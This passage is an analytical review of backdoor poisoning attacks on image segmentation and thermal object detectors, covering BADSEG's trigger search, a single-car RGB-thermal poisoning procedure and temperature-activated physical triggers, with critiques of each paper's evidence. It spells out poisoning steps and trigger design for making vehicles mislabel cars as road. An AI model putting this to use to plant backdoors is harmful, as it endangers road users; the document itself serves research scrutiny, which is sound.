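For the phantom car, Zhang and colleagues counted only the pixels in the region where it was supposed to appear.

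The attacks succeeded at similar rates, from 91% to 98%, but their effect on clean accuracy varied by network. Zhang and colleagues consider clean accuracy comparable to that of unpoisoned networks. ConvNeXt-T did lose less than one percentage point, but PSPNet fell from 58.9% without poisoning to between 49% and 51% after three of the four attacks. A developer who knew the unpoisoned score would probably notice a loss of eight to ten points.

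The attacks also poisoned a large share of the training data. The main results match those the paper lists for a 20% poisoning rate, or about 1,400 of BDD100K's 7,000 training images. At a 5% rate, the four attacks still reached 88% to 93% on ConvNeXt-T.

### How BADSEG chooses a trigger

The attacker in BADSEG builds the surrogate model on a common network design and uses it to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, quantity (the number of copies) and intensity (how strongly it shows against the image). For attacks on objects, Zhang and colleagues allow 4 shapes, 6 sizes, 3 positions, 5 quantities and 7 intensities, which makes 2,520 combinations.

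Training normally improves a number by nudging it in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work for a choice between a circle and a square, because there is nothing in between to nudge towards. The Gumbel-Softmax method gets around the problem by blending the options at first and gradually sharpening the blend into a choice. Each option i starts with a probability p, and its weight in the blend is

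weight of option i = exp((g_i + log p_i) / τ) / sum over all options j of exp((g_j + log p_j) / τ)

where g is random noise, drawn afresh for each option, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how sharp the blend is. Suppose intensities of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally probable and draw noise of 0.3 and −0.1. At τ = 1 the weights are about 0.60 and 0.40, which gives a trigger of intensity 0.48. At τ = 0.1 they are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the intensity is 0.404, almost a pure choice of the first option.

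At each step the attacker adds the blended trigger to the images, runs the surrogate on them, and measures how far its output is from the false labels. Because the blend varies smoothly with the probabilities, the attacker can adjust the probabilities to reduce that error. The noise varies the options the attacker tries, and the temperature falls during the search. At the end the attacker takes the most probable option for each setting.

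The search picked a triangle of intensity 0.6 to make the model label cars as people and a circle of intensity 0.4 to make it label cars as road. Each shape was an eighth as wide as the car and placed at its centre. Surrogate models with different architectures led to largely the same settings, which supports the claim that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim model's design.

It's less clear that the search is worth the trouble. Across all four shapes, the ASR for turning cars into people ranged only from 92.8% to 93.7%. The headline figure for that attack is also identical to the one the paper gives for a circle of intensity 0.4, not for the triangle that the search selected. Two settings did matter. Turning sidewalk into road worked on only 49% of pixels with a single trigger but on 93% with five, presumably because sidewalk covers so much of the image. And position mattered a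 great deal for making cars vanish:

| Trigger position | Car to person | Car to road |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the car | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Random spot on the car | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Off the car | 90.2% | 70.1% |

Zhang and colleagues present BADSEG's 94% as a clear advance over Influencer, which reached 83% when they re-ran it on the same network and dataset. But Influencer's trigger has to stay off the car, and BADSEG reached only 70% under that restriction, so much of its lead seems to come from being able to put the trigger on the car. Even the comparison with both triggers off the car is imperfect, because they differ in size and strength. However, Lan and colleagues found almost no difference when they allowed their own trigger to overlap the car.

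### Choosing classes by feature distance

BADSEG also includes a rule for choosing the victim and target classes. The surrogate turns each pixel into a list of features, and the attacker averages these lists over all pixels of a class to get its centre. The distance between two classes is then the ordinary straight-line distance between their centres:

distance(A, B) = √(sum over all features of (centre of A − centre of B)²)

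Classes that lie close together should be easier to confuse. Building and vegetation were the closest pair, at a normalised distance of 0.067, followed by car and road at 0.074, while car and person were 0.192 apart. Three surrogate models produced similar rankings, and those from PSPNet and DeepLabV3 were almost identical.

The results only weakly support the rule. The attack made the model label cars as road with an ASR of 94.3%, the highest of 11 background targets, but the rate was almost as high for vegetation, 92.5% for sky, and 90.6% for wall, the lowest. ASR varied far more with the choice of victim class, but some victim classes were rare in the training data, so distance can't fully explain that variation either.

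### Attacking one object, or only red cars

When BADSEG's object-level attack targeted a single car in an image, the attack success rate (ASR) was 89% for relabeling the car as a person and 91% for relabeling it as road, compared with 94% for each when it targeted every car. An attacker can therefore target one car with only a small drop in ASR, and the rest of the scene can look normal.

It is harder to judge how well the attack spares the other cars, because the evidence is accuracy under attack, which is averaged over 19 classes. That score stayed at 62% to 64% with a single target, but if the IoU for the remaining cars fell from 90% to 45%, it would drop by only about 2.4 points. A separate score for the untouched cars would show how much the attack affects them.

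In the conditional version, the backdoor should activate only when the trigger appears together with another feature. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the network should label a red car with the trigger as road, but still label a red car without the trigger, or a blue car with it, as a car. The attack success rate was 90% to 92% for road and 95% to 99% for person, depending on how many of the poisoned images met the condition. These rates cover only cases in which the backdoor should activate. The paper gives no separate rate for triggered cars of other colours, which would be needed to show that the network had learned the condition.

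### Are all networks equally exposed?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers, which relate distant parts of an image through attention, are about as vulnerable as conventional networks. With BADSEG's four main attacks, three transformer-based networks had ASRs of 90% to 98%. Brosch and Maag's experiments, published in October 2026, are less uniform. They ran eight attacks on Cityscapes at a 10% poisoning rate, against the convolutional DeepLabV3+ and a transformer called SegFormer. With no defence, the ASRs in per cent were:

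| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer, NNI | 88.6 | 26.4 |
| Influencer, PRL | 97.4 | 28.7 |
| Object-Free | 60.8 | 45.3 |
| ConSeg | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 95.5 | 87.4 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 97.0 | 86.2 |
| BADSEG, road to car | 96.9 | 94.1 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 96.8 | 95.5 |

Influencer made DeepLabV3+ label most car pixels as road, but it did so for little more than a quarter of them on SegFormer. Other attacks worked well on SegFormer, with ConSeg and all four BADSEG attacks exceeding 86%. The distance between trigger and victim doesn't fully explain Influencer's weaker result on SegFormer, because ConSeg's trigger isn't placed on the victim either.

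Lan and colleagues had found the reverse. SegFormer was the easiest network to attack, with ASRs of 96% for NNI and 98% for PRL on the same dataset, at the same poisoning rate and with the same pair of classes. They attributed this to its transformer encoder, which takes in the whole image and so can connect a car to a distant trigger. Zhang and colleagues say two of their transformers were slightly harder to attack because attention across the whole image can dilute a small local trigger, but neither group tested its explanation.

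Lan and colleagues used the smallest SegFormer encoder, MiT-B0, while Brosch and Maag used the much larger MiT-B5. Differences in training or in how each group implemented the attack could matter just as much as encoder size. At least one of Brosch and Maag's poisoned SegFormers had a clean accuracy of only about 48%, compared with 80% for an unpoisoned one, so some of their training runs may not show how well the attacks can work.

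Results also vary by dataset. Brosch and Maag found that attacks turning objects into background barely worked on ADE20K, where Li and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 80% for turning people into palm trees. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, Brosch and Maag measured success rates of 99.7% for ConSeg and 12% for NNI, while Lan and colleagues had measured 98% for NNI on the same dataset.

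Every architecture in these studies was highly vulnerable to at least one attack, which is strong evidence that segmentation networks can learn backdoors, but not that they are all equally vulnerable. ASR depends on the attack, network, dataset and training procedure, and changing one of them can lower it from 98% to 29%. A low ASR is only weak evidence that a network is safe, because a different attack may succeed.

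## How does the attack on RGB-thermal segmentation work, and how well?

Jiao and colleagues presented their attack in August 2025 at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. A poisoning procedure ties the trigger to a single car in each altered image, and an optimisation procedure designs a pair of triggers, one for the colour image and one for the thermal image. With 5% of the training pairs poisoned, the network assigned the false class to 87% of the attacked cars' pixels on the FMB dataset and 85% on MFNet. The poisoning procedure seems to account for most of the attack's success. The optimised triggers help a great deal on FMB when few examples are poisoned, but much less on MFNet.

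### Attacking one car instead of all of them

To define the attack, Jiao and colleagues treat an image as a set of objects instead of a grid of pixels. Let S be the backdoored network and S(o) the class it gives to the pixels of object o. In a class-level attack, the trigger can be anywhere in the image, and

S(o) = target class, if o belongs to the victim class

S(o) = true class of o, for everything else

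In an object-level attack, the trigger sits on one particular victim object, v, and

S(v) = target class

S(o) = true class of o, for everything else, including other objects of the victim class

One of the paper's illustrations shows a street with three cars. A trigger from the Influencer attack, placed away from the cars, makes the model label all three as sky. The object-level trigger makes the model label only the car carrying it as sky. This attack is more discreet, because a vehicle that suddenly stops detecting any cars is more likely to raise an alarm.

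The paper doesn't explain how the attack tells one car from another. The simplest method would treat each connected patch of car pixels as one object, so two overlapping cars would count as one and the attack would affect both.

Zhang and colleagues later wrote that previous work had overlooked single-object attacks, among other threats. Their comparison covers three camera-only attacks but not the RGB-thermal one, which had appeared seven months earlier.

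### Poisoning one car per image

Jiao and colleagues call their poisoning procedure Precise Data Poisoning. It starts from the training pairs that contain at least one car. For each pair it chooses to alter, the attacker does the following:

1. Count the pixels of every car and discard any car that isn't more than twice the trigger's area.
2. Pick one of the remaining cars at random.
3. Place the colour trigger and the thermal trigger at that car's centroid, in their respective images.
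4. Relabel that car, and nothing else, as the target class.

The size limit stops the trigger from covering the whole car. The trigger in the main experiments is 45 by 45 pixels, or 2,025 pixels in total, so a car must occupy more than 4,050 pixels to qualify, about 1.3% of a 480-by-640 image. This rules out distant cars.

The centroid is the average position of the car's pixels:

centroid column = sum of the column numbers of all the car's pixels / number of pixels

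and likewise for the row. How strongly the trigger shows depends on a number α between 0 and 1:

altered pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × trigger pixel

α measures the trigger's opacity, although the paper calls it "transparency". At α = 1, the trigger hides the car completely. At α = 0.1, a trigger pixel of brightness 200 over a car pixel of brightness 100 gives a brightness of 110, and the change is hard to see.

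The new mask follows from

new mask = (1 − M) × old mask + M × target class

where M is 1 on the chosen car and 0 everywhere else. Suppose an image contains cars of 12,000, 5,000 and 1,500 pixels. The smallest fails the size test. If the attacker's random choice falls on the 5,000-pixel car, the trigger covers about 40% of it and the mask now calls it a sign. The other two cars keep their correct labels.

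Those correct labels make the attack selective. In Influencer's poisoned images every car has the false label, so the network learns to give that label to every car in a scene that contains the trigger. Here a poisoned image contains a mislabelled car with a trigger alongside correctly labelled cars without one, and the network can fit both only by using the trigger's location.

In the poisoned images, the trigger appears only on cars. Jiao and colleagues say the backdoor activates only on cars, but nothing in the training data teaches the network to ignore a trigger on a wall or a lorry. The network might have learned to label the trigger and whatever object surrounds it as a sign. The paper gives no success rate for triggers on other objects.

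### Designing a trigger for each camera

Jiao and colleagues first pasted the Hello Kitty picture from earlier attacks into the colour image and a greyscale copy into the thermal image. This worked, but they saw three problems with it. The cartoon cat looks nothing like a street, which they argue makes it harder for the network to learn. The greyscale copy doesn't resemble the thermal images a fused network normally receives. And a picture with many shades of grey would be difficult to reproduce as a pattern of temperatures.

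The replacement, Cross-Modality Trigger Generation, computes both triggers using a network already trained on clean data. The colour trigger is a texture that begins as random noise. Its pixels can take any value from 0 to 255, whereas the pixel changes in adversarial examples are usually limited to keep them invisible.

The thermal trigger is much simpler, a grid of 8 by 8 squares, each either black or white. Behind each square is an adjustable number between −0.5 and 0.5, and the pattern comes from

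thermal trigger = project(enlarge(sign(t), a))

where t is the 8-by-8 grid of numbers and a is the trigger's width in pixels. The sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative, and the last step turns the result into 1 (white) or 0 (black). A square whose number is 0.3 is white, and if the optimisation lowers that number to −0.2, the square turns black.

Jiao and colleagues describe the mapping as differentiable but don't explain how they handle the sign function, which is flat on both sides of zero. A small change in t usually changes nothing, so ordinary gradient descent has no direction to follow. A common workaround is to treat the function as a straight line when calculating the gradient.

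The optimisation looks for the trigger pair T that solves

minimise over T: the average, over all cars o, of L(C(o + T), target)

Here C is the clean network, o + T is a car with both triggers on it, and L is the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from a mask that labels the entire car as the target class. The average runs over all the cars in the training set, so the optimization produces one pair of triggers for all of them. The idea comes from universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on many images.

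At each step, the attacker updates the triggers with

new T = limit(T − step size × sign(gradient of L with respect to T))

The gradient shows whether raising each adjustable number would increase or reduce the loss. Every number then moves by the same small amount in the direction that reduces the loss, and "limit" brings back any that have left their permitted range. The loss comes from the network's fused output, so the two triggers are optimised together, in that the gradient for the colour texture depends on the current thermal pattern and vice versa.

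The loss is the same one the victim network trains on. It adds a form of cross-entropy to Dice loss, which is low when the predicted and labelled regions overlap well.

An optimised trigger can make the backdoor easier to train even if it doesn't change the clean network's labels. Suppose the clean network gives a car pixel a score of 4 for "car" and 0 for "sign", and the trigger raises the "sign" score to 3. The pixel is still labelled "car", but poisoned training now needs to add just over 1 to the "sign" score to change the label, compared with just over 4 for a trigger that doesn't affect the clean network's scores. If this is how it works, the optimised trigger should help most when there are few poisoned examples, and its advantage over a fixed picture should shrink as more are added.

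### The network under attack

Jiao and colleagues tested the attack on EAEFNet, which they chose for its accuracy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced this network in *Explicit Attention-Enhanced Fusion for RGB-Thermal Perception Tasks*. They designed it to handle scenes where both cameras, only one, or neither provides useful features.

EAEFNet compares a number that summarises the colour features with one that summarises the thermal features, the idea that Tan and Liang later borrowed. It then splits the signal between two branches, sending most of it through the first when the two numbers have the same sign and through the second when their signs differ.

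The weights of the two branches always add up to 1. Liang and colleagues note that adding the branches would give back the original features, so they process the first branch further before combining the two. The second branch is meant to preserve features that only one camera supports, which could include a strong response to a colour trigger.

The victim class was "car" in every experiment. The main target class was "sign" on FMB, which has 1,220 training pairs and 280 test pairs, and "bump" (a speed bump) on MFNet, which has 784 and 393. The training settings followed the original EAEFNet paper, apart from the batch size and image size. That paper didn't use FMB, though, and it describes two versions of the network, one with a larger encoder than the other. The attack paper doesn't specify which it used.

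### Results by poisoning rate

Jiao and colleagues compared three triggers, all with the same poisoning procedure: the static Hello Kitty picture, the optimised pair at full opacity, and a faint version of the optimised pair with an opacity of 0.1 in the colour image and 0.2 in the thermal one. The attack success rates (ASRs), in per cent, were:

| Poisoning rate | FMB, static | FMB, optimised | FMB, faint | MFNet, static | MFNet, optimised | MFNet, faint |
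|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.1 | 68.5 | 24.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 23.4 |
| 2% | 53.8 | 77.1 | 54.4 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| 5% | 65.5 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| 7% | 70.5 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 83.4 |
| 10% | 79.2 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| 15% | 80.1 | 89.1 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.3 |

On FMB, the optimised trigger clearly outperforms the static one. At a 1% poisoning rate, or about 12 training pairs, it reaches 68.5%, twice the static trigger's figure. The gap narrows from 34 points to about 8 or 9 at the two highest poisoning rates.

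For MFNet, by contrast, the optimised trigger leads only at the lower poisoning rates, by 8 points at 1% and by less than 4 at 5%. The static trigger is ahead by 3 points at 10%, and the two are practically level at 15%. The network evidently learns the cartoon cat easily when given enough poisoned examples. The results therefore fit the head-start explanation better than the claim that an unnatural picture makes a poor trigger.

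It isn't clear why the results on the two datasets differ so much. The datasets have different scenes and labels, but the experiments also used a different target class on each, and a ready-made texture may help more for "sign" than for "bump". Testing the static trigger with several target classes on the same dataset would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper varies the target class only for the optimised trigger.

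Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, and several rates fall when the attacker poisons more data, which suggests random variation of about two points. If the test attacks one car per image, as the poisoning does, the FMB figures are also based on at most 280 cars, and fewer once images without a large enough car are removed.

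The faint trigger performs surprisingly well. It does worse than the static one at a 1% poisoning rate, matches it at 2%, and on FMB reaches 85.1% at a 5% rate, nearly as high as the full-strength version. Apparently the network needs more examples to learn a weak signal but can then use it almost as reliably. Jiao and colleagues credit this to the target-class information in the optimised texture. They may be right, but they don't report results for a faint static trigger, the obvious comparison. They also show the faint trigger only in pictures and don't measure how visible it is, whereas Zhang and colleagues assessed their own triggers with three standard image-similarity measures.

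### Clean accuracy is less stable than it sounds

The paper describes accuracy on clean images as stable. For the optimised trigger on FMB, its figures in per cent are:

| Poisoning rate | ASR | Accuracy under attack (PBA) | Clean accuracy (CBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 47.9 | 49.8 |
| 1% | 68.5 | 43.1 | 45.3 |
| 2% | 77.1 | 42.2 | 45.4 |
| 5% | 86.6 | 42.6 | 45.1 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 43.3 | 45.0 |

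Poisoning lowers the network's clean accuracy from 49.75% to about 45%, a loss of 4 to 5 points, and clean accuracy then stays stable as the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 10%. Jiao and colleagues themselves write that a poisoned model's clean accuracy should closely match that of a model trained on clean data. Lan and colleagues' camera-only attack lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point in one experiment.

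Poisoning 12 training pairs lowers the score by 4.5 points, but poisoning ten times as many lowers it by only 4.8. If the false labels caused the drop, adding more of them should cause a much larger one. Perhaps the clean and poisoned networks differed in some other part of their training, or the single clean run happened to go well. In either case, the poison itself might lower the score by less than 4 points, and the attack would be harder to notice than the table suggests. Repeating both kinds of training a few times would settle the question.

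*MRFS Mutually Reinforcing Image Fusion and Segmentation* (2024), which proposes a competing network, reports a score of 58.0% for EAEFNet on clean FMB data, about 8 points higher than the unpoisoned network in the attack paper. *FusionSAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also reports 58.0%, but its scores for the individual classes are identical to those in the MRFS paper as well, so the result was probably copied rather than measured again.

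Part of the difference might come from how the papers count classes. FMB has 15 labels with background and 14 without it. Adding a background class with a score of zero would reduce 58.0% to 54.1%, which leaves more than 4 points unexplained. Shorter training, smaller images or the smaller version of EAEFNet could account for the rest. The gap means that the attack succeeded against a weaker EAEFNet than the best available, and a better-trained one might be easier or harder to poison.

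The paper reports no clean accuracy for MFNet, with or without poisoning. Its general statement about stability covers both datasets, but all the supporting figures come from FMB. Liang and colleagues measured 58.9% on MFNet for the larger EAEFNet and 55.9% for the smaller one, so a comparison would have been easy.

### Does the trigger need the backdoor?

Most of the trigger's effect comes from the backdoor. The trigger is optimised to make a clean network mislabel cars, so it might work without poisoning, as an ordinary adversarial patch, but on an unpoisoned network it changes only 9.0% of the attacked cars' pixels to "sign" (the 0% row of the table). The figure rises to 68.5% with 12 poisoned pairs and 86.6% with 61.

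Even the 9% may overstate what the trigger does to a clean network. The success rate counts all the pixels of the car, including those underneath the trigger. The trigger covers nearly half of a car that barely meets the size limit, and 10% of a 20,000-pixel car. A clean network could easily average 9% by labelling part of the patch as a sign, even if it labelled the visible parts of the car correctly.

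The 86.6% of a car's pixels that the poisoned network labels as "sign" also include pixels of the trigger, which isn't part of the car. The trigger alone can't explain such a high success rate, except perhaps on unusually small cars, but a separate figure for the pixels outside the trigger would be a fairer measure of how far the false label spreads.

### Changing the target class and the size of the trigger

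The attack works for several target classes. With FMB and a 5% poisoning rate, the results in per cent were:

| Car relabelled as | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 86.6 | 45.1 |
| Person | 86.9 | 45.5 |
| Vegetation | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| Road | 88.4 | 43.4 |
| Sky | 80.3 | 44.7 |

Road is the most worrying of these, because labeling a car as "road" gives the planning system no reason to brake. It also had the highest success rate, as it did among the background classes in BADSEG's camera-only tests. However, it reduced clean accuracy the most, by more than 6 points compared with the unpoisoned network.

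Jiao and colleagues also tested smaller triggers. The ASR was 87.9% at 35 by 35 pixels, slightly higher than at the full 45 by 45, but fell to 83.2% at 25 by 25 and 78.3% at 15 by 15. They conclude that size hardly matters. The 8-point drop from the full-size trigger to the smallest isn't negligible, but the smallest has only a ninth of the area and covers less than 0.1% of the image. Influencer's basic attack almost completely failed with a trigger 25 pixels wide. Jiao and colleagues put the trigger on the car itself, which probably explains much of the difference, because the network doesn't have to connect the car to something elsewhere in the scene.

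The results for different trigger sizes are hard to compare because the minimum size of a car depends on the size of the trigger. With a 15-pixel trigger, a car needs only 450 pixels to qualify. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers applied this rule for each trigger size or used the same cars throughout. If they applied it each time, they tested the smaller triggers on a larger and more difficult set of cars, and the 78.3% would be more impressive than it looks. If they used the same cars, the result gives no information about attacks on distant vehicles.

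### How much does the thermal trigger contribute?

A finer thermal pattern did not improve the attack. With the colour trigger kept the same size, the ASR was 86.6% for a grid of 8 by 8 squares, 84.8% for 15 by 15, 86.1% for 25 by 25 and 82.2% for 35 by 35. Jiao and colleagues see this as an advantage for the attacker, since a coarse pattern should be easier to build. But the network may largely ignore the thermal trigger, which would also explain the similar rates.

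Their opacity test partly supports the second reading. They tried five levels for each trigger (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0) in all combinations, on both datasets and at a 5% poisoning rate, and concluded that the colour texture plays the dominant role in planting the backdoor. However, none of the levels is zero, so the experiment can't show whether either trigger would work alone.

This matters because Wang and colleagues found backdoor modality collapse in an image generator, where one of two triggers produced nearly all of the attack's effect. If that happened here, an attacker could leave out the thermal trigger, which is harder to produce in the real world. The attack would then be more practical than the paper suggests, but much less of a cross-modality attack.

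The dominance of colour also doesn't prove that EAEFNet relies more on its colour camera, because the colour trigger gave the optimiser far more to adjust. At 45 by 45 pixels with three colour values per pixel, it has 6,075 adjustable values, each with a wide range, while the thermal trigger has 64 squares that can be only black or white. An optimiser will put more of the target class's appearance into the trigger with more room for it. A richer thermal pattern and a plainer colour one might shift the balance.

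### How selective is the attack?

The paper's main novelty is that the attack can target a single car, but the evidence for this is mostly visual. In one set of pictures, Jiao and colleagues put the trigger on the first of two cars in a scene, then on the second, and then on both. Each time, the network mislabels the marked car or cars, and its labels for the rest of the scene don't change. These examples show that selective attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

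The closest measure of damage to neighbouring cars is accuracy under attack, which excludes the triggered car but includes all the others. As in BADSEG's single-car tests, the average over all classes changes little when those other cars are mislabelled. Poisoning lowers accuracy under attack by about 5 points. That drop could reflect a good deal of damage to neighbouring cars, but it could equally be part of the general loss of clean accuracy.

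The share of untouched cars' pixels that change to the target class would be more informative, as would the same share in images with no trigger. The paper also offers no class-level attack on EAEFNet for comparison, only an illustration of one. It is therefore uncertain how much more selective the new poisoning procedure is, though its labelling of neighbouring cars gives good reason to expect a large difference.

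### What the attacker needs, and what the tests leave out

To optimise the trigger, the attacker needs a clean, trained copy of the victim's network, or at least a similar one, and access to the cars in the training set. These requirements are realistic for an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset and expects developers to train a well-known open-source network on it. They are much less realistic against a company that trains a private network on its own recordings. BADSEG requires less, because its attacker works from similar data and a stand-in model.

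Jiao and colleagues designed the optimised trigger on EAEFNet and then attacked EAEFNet, so there is no evidence on whether it would transfer to another RGB-thermal network. The static trigger avoids this problem because it requires no model. On the MFNet dataset, it reached 81.4% at a 5% poisoning rate, less than 4 points behind the optimised trigger. This may be the more important result for judging the danger, because it means that an attacker who knows nothing about the network can come close to the full attack on at least one dataset.

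The experiments cover only one network and don't test any defence, whether a check on the training data or a repair of the finished model. They are also entirely digital, with no trial using a real camera. The claim that the triggers are physically realisable is based on the simplicity of the thermal grid.

No later backdoor attack on RGB-thermal segmentation appears to have been published by December 2026. Research on fooling systems that combine colour and thermal images has continued, but with test-time attacks on detectors, which draw boxes around objects. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that hides its wearer from such detectors. A single garment was optimised against several fusion methods at once, including early, middle and late fusion, whereas the backdoor experiments are limited to a single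 design. The garment's colour and thermal patterns do not overlap, while the two backdoor triggers occupy the same spot on the car, which is easy in an image file but harder with real materials. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (September 2026) also attacks detectors that combine visible and infrared images, apparently without poisoning their training data.

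## Can a trigger work on a real thermal camera?

A trigger can work on a real thermal camera if it is based on temperature. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Physical Backdoor*, with success rates of up to 98.4% in a car park and at a road junction. They attacked object detectors that used only a thermal camera. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on an RGB-thermal segmentation network, so theirs is the closest physical evidence, though it covers a narrow range of conditions.

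### Why a printed pattern fades

A sticker shows up on a colour camera because its inks reflect light differently. A thermal camera mainly records what a surface emits, which follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

emitted power per square metre = emissivity × σ × T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, about 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. (The law adds up all wavelengths and a thermal camera records only a band of them, so it is an approximation here.) The inks on a sticker are at nearly the same temperature and usually have similar emissivities, so the pattern largely vanishes, like the printed chessboard that engineers can't use to calibrate a thermal camera. Warming the whole sticker from 300 K to 310 K, on the other hand, raises its emission by about 14%. The network would see a brighter patch with hardly any pattern on it.

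Sunlight can make a printed pattern partly visible to a thermal camera, because dark ink absorbs more sunlight than pale ink and gets warmer. According to *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, an earlier attack called CDUPatch uses this link between colour and infrared absorption to fool both RGB and thermal cameras with one patch. But patches that work on both cameras tend to need extreme colour contrasts, such as pure black and white blocks, to produce enough difference in the infrared, and that difference should fade after sunset.

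### From temperature to grey value

Yin and colleagues fitted a relation in which the pixel value rises with the fourth power of temperature. Nearly all the thermal images in their datasets ran from 0, the darkest value, to 255, the brightest. They concluded that the coldest thing in the surroundings maps to 0 and the hottest to 255. A straight line in T⁴ between those two points is

pixel value = 255 × (T⁴ − Tmin⁴) / (Tmax⁴ − Tmin⁴)

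where Tmin and Tmax are the lowest and highest temperatures in the scene.

Suppose a trigger is at 35 °C and the rest of the scene ranges from 20 to 50 °C. The trigger's pixel value is about 118, a medium grey. If a car with an 80 °C exhaust pipe drives into view, the value falls to about 51. On a winter day when the coldest surface is at −5 °C and the hottest is still at 50 °C, the value is about 171. The network therefore receives three different greys from a trigger whose temperature hasn't changed. A camera that scales its images differently would produce other values.

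The trigger's main property is therefore its temperature relative to the rest of the scene, which an attacker controls only partly.

### Two backdoors in thermal detectors

Yin and colleagues built two kinds of backdoor for thermal detectors. In the object-affecting attack, the trigger changes the result for the object that carries it. In the range-affecting attack, the trigger changes the results for objects within a set distance of it in the image. Each attack could make the detector mislabel a car, for example as a "person", or miss it.

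Most of the detailed results come from digital tests, in which the trigger was a plain grey patch added to existing thermal images. With the default settings, including a poisoning rate of 20%, the object-affecting attack succeeded 97.9% of the time. Lower poisoning rates also worked:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 5% | 92.5% |

These detector figures look similar to those for the attack on RGB-thermal segmentation, but they measure attack success on whole objects rather than as a share of pixels.

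A plain patch can lower the detector's accuracy on clean images enough to expose the attack. With the default patch, a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the object's box, clean accuracy fell by 5.6 points for people and 3.4 for cars. When Yin and colleagues cut the patch to a quarter of that area, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points for cars and 36 for people, a loss that a developer would notice immediately. Mid-grey patches also lowered clean accuracy a lot. Presumably a small grey patch resembles many ordinary things in a thermal image, so the detector finds triggers that aren't there.

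Yin and colleagues also tried BadDet, an earlier backdoor attack designed for detectors that use colour cameras. On thermal images, BadDet succeeded in mislabelling a single object 30% of the time and in making an object disappear 45% of the time, compared with 97% and 99% for their own attack. This is fairly good evidence that triggers don't carry over easily from colour to thermal images. The comparison for the range-affecting attack is less fair, because BadDet had to affect the entire image, while theirs had to affect only a region around the trigger.

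### A backdoor with a temperature range

One type of backdoor activates only within a band of temperatures. In one digital example, the trigger made a car disappear or change its label when the patch had a pixel value from 0 to 63, but the detector recognised the car correctly when the value was from 64 to 255. Another model had an activation band from 192 to 255 and an attack success rate of 95.4%.

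The trigger's temperature can also set how far the range-affecting attack reaches. In Yin and colleagues' illustration, the coldest possible trigger affects objects within 80 pixels, and the hottest affects objects within 160.

This lets the attacker turn the trigger on and off. An object could stay on a street for days and become a trigger only when its temperature changed. Someone who photographed the scene and ran the pictures through the model might find nothing wrong.

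The trigger may be hard to control, though. The 35 °C trigger in the example above starts at a pixel value of 118, outside the band from 0 to 63, but drops to 51, inside the band, when the hot exhaust pipe comes into view. If the camera rescales every image this way, a passing vehicle could activate or deactivate the backdoor. Yin and colleagues, aware that real-world temperatures vary, trained six models, each with a trigger of a different brightness, and tested every model on all six brightnesses. They suggest that an attacker could choose settings that carry over well to other brightnesses. This test covers only part of the problem, because it changes the trigger's brightness but not the rest of the image.

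### The car park and the junction

Yin and colleagues recorded real triggers with a thermal camera at the two sites. The highest success rate was 98.4%, practically the same as the best digital results. These physical tests show that a real object can activate a backdoor in a thermal detector despite the camera's blur and noise, which no digital test can establish.

The result is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere, because the training and test frames came from the same videos. Neighbouring frames show the same car in almost the same place, against the same background and with the trigger at the same temperature, so a network can do very well on a test frame by memorising the training frame next to it. A stricter test would train the model on one site and test it on the other, or at least train and test on recordings from different days.

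Each condition had a few hundred frames, but they may not be independent. At ten frames per second, 300 frames last half a minute. If they show one car driving past, they are closer to a single trial than to 300. A success rate of 98.4% over 300 independent frames would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but with only one car, that margin would be a poor guide to results on the next one. The 98.4% is also the best result, so it shouldn't be read as an average.

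All the recordings came from one camera in warm weather, and none were made in rain. The attack might work in winter, but a cold background would change the trigger's grey value, as in the example above. Rain would cool an exposed surface, and wet surroundings might already have less contrast. A different camera could have a different resolution or convert temperature to grey differently.

It is also unclear how well a trigger works at a distance. When a car is twice as far away, it and its trigger cover a quarter as many pixels. The digital tests with smaller patches don't show whether a model trained on large triggers would respond to a small one on the road, because the models in those tests were trained on small triggers. For a vehicle at speed, the distance at which the backdoor first activates may matter more than the peak success rate.

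### What recent thermal attacks add

No newer physical study of thermal backdoors seems to have appeared by December 2026. Work on physical backdoors has continued with ordinary cameras, including *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on object detectors. *CIS-BA* describes backdoor research on detection as still in its early stages. Recent thermal studies mostly concern adversarial examples. Their success rates don't apply to backdoors, but their patterns also have to show up in a thermal camera's image.

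A recurring difficulty is maintaining a heat pattern. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that active heat sources are hard to leave in place for long because they need power and careful control. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that heat spreads sideways and escapes into the air, so sharp edges blur and the temperature drifts. It also notes that fine grids degrade at long range because thermal cameras have low resolution.

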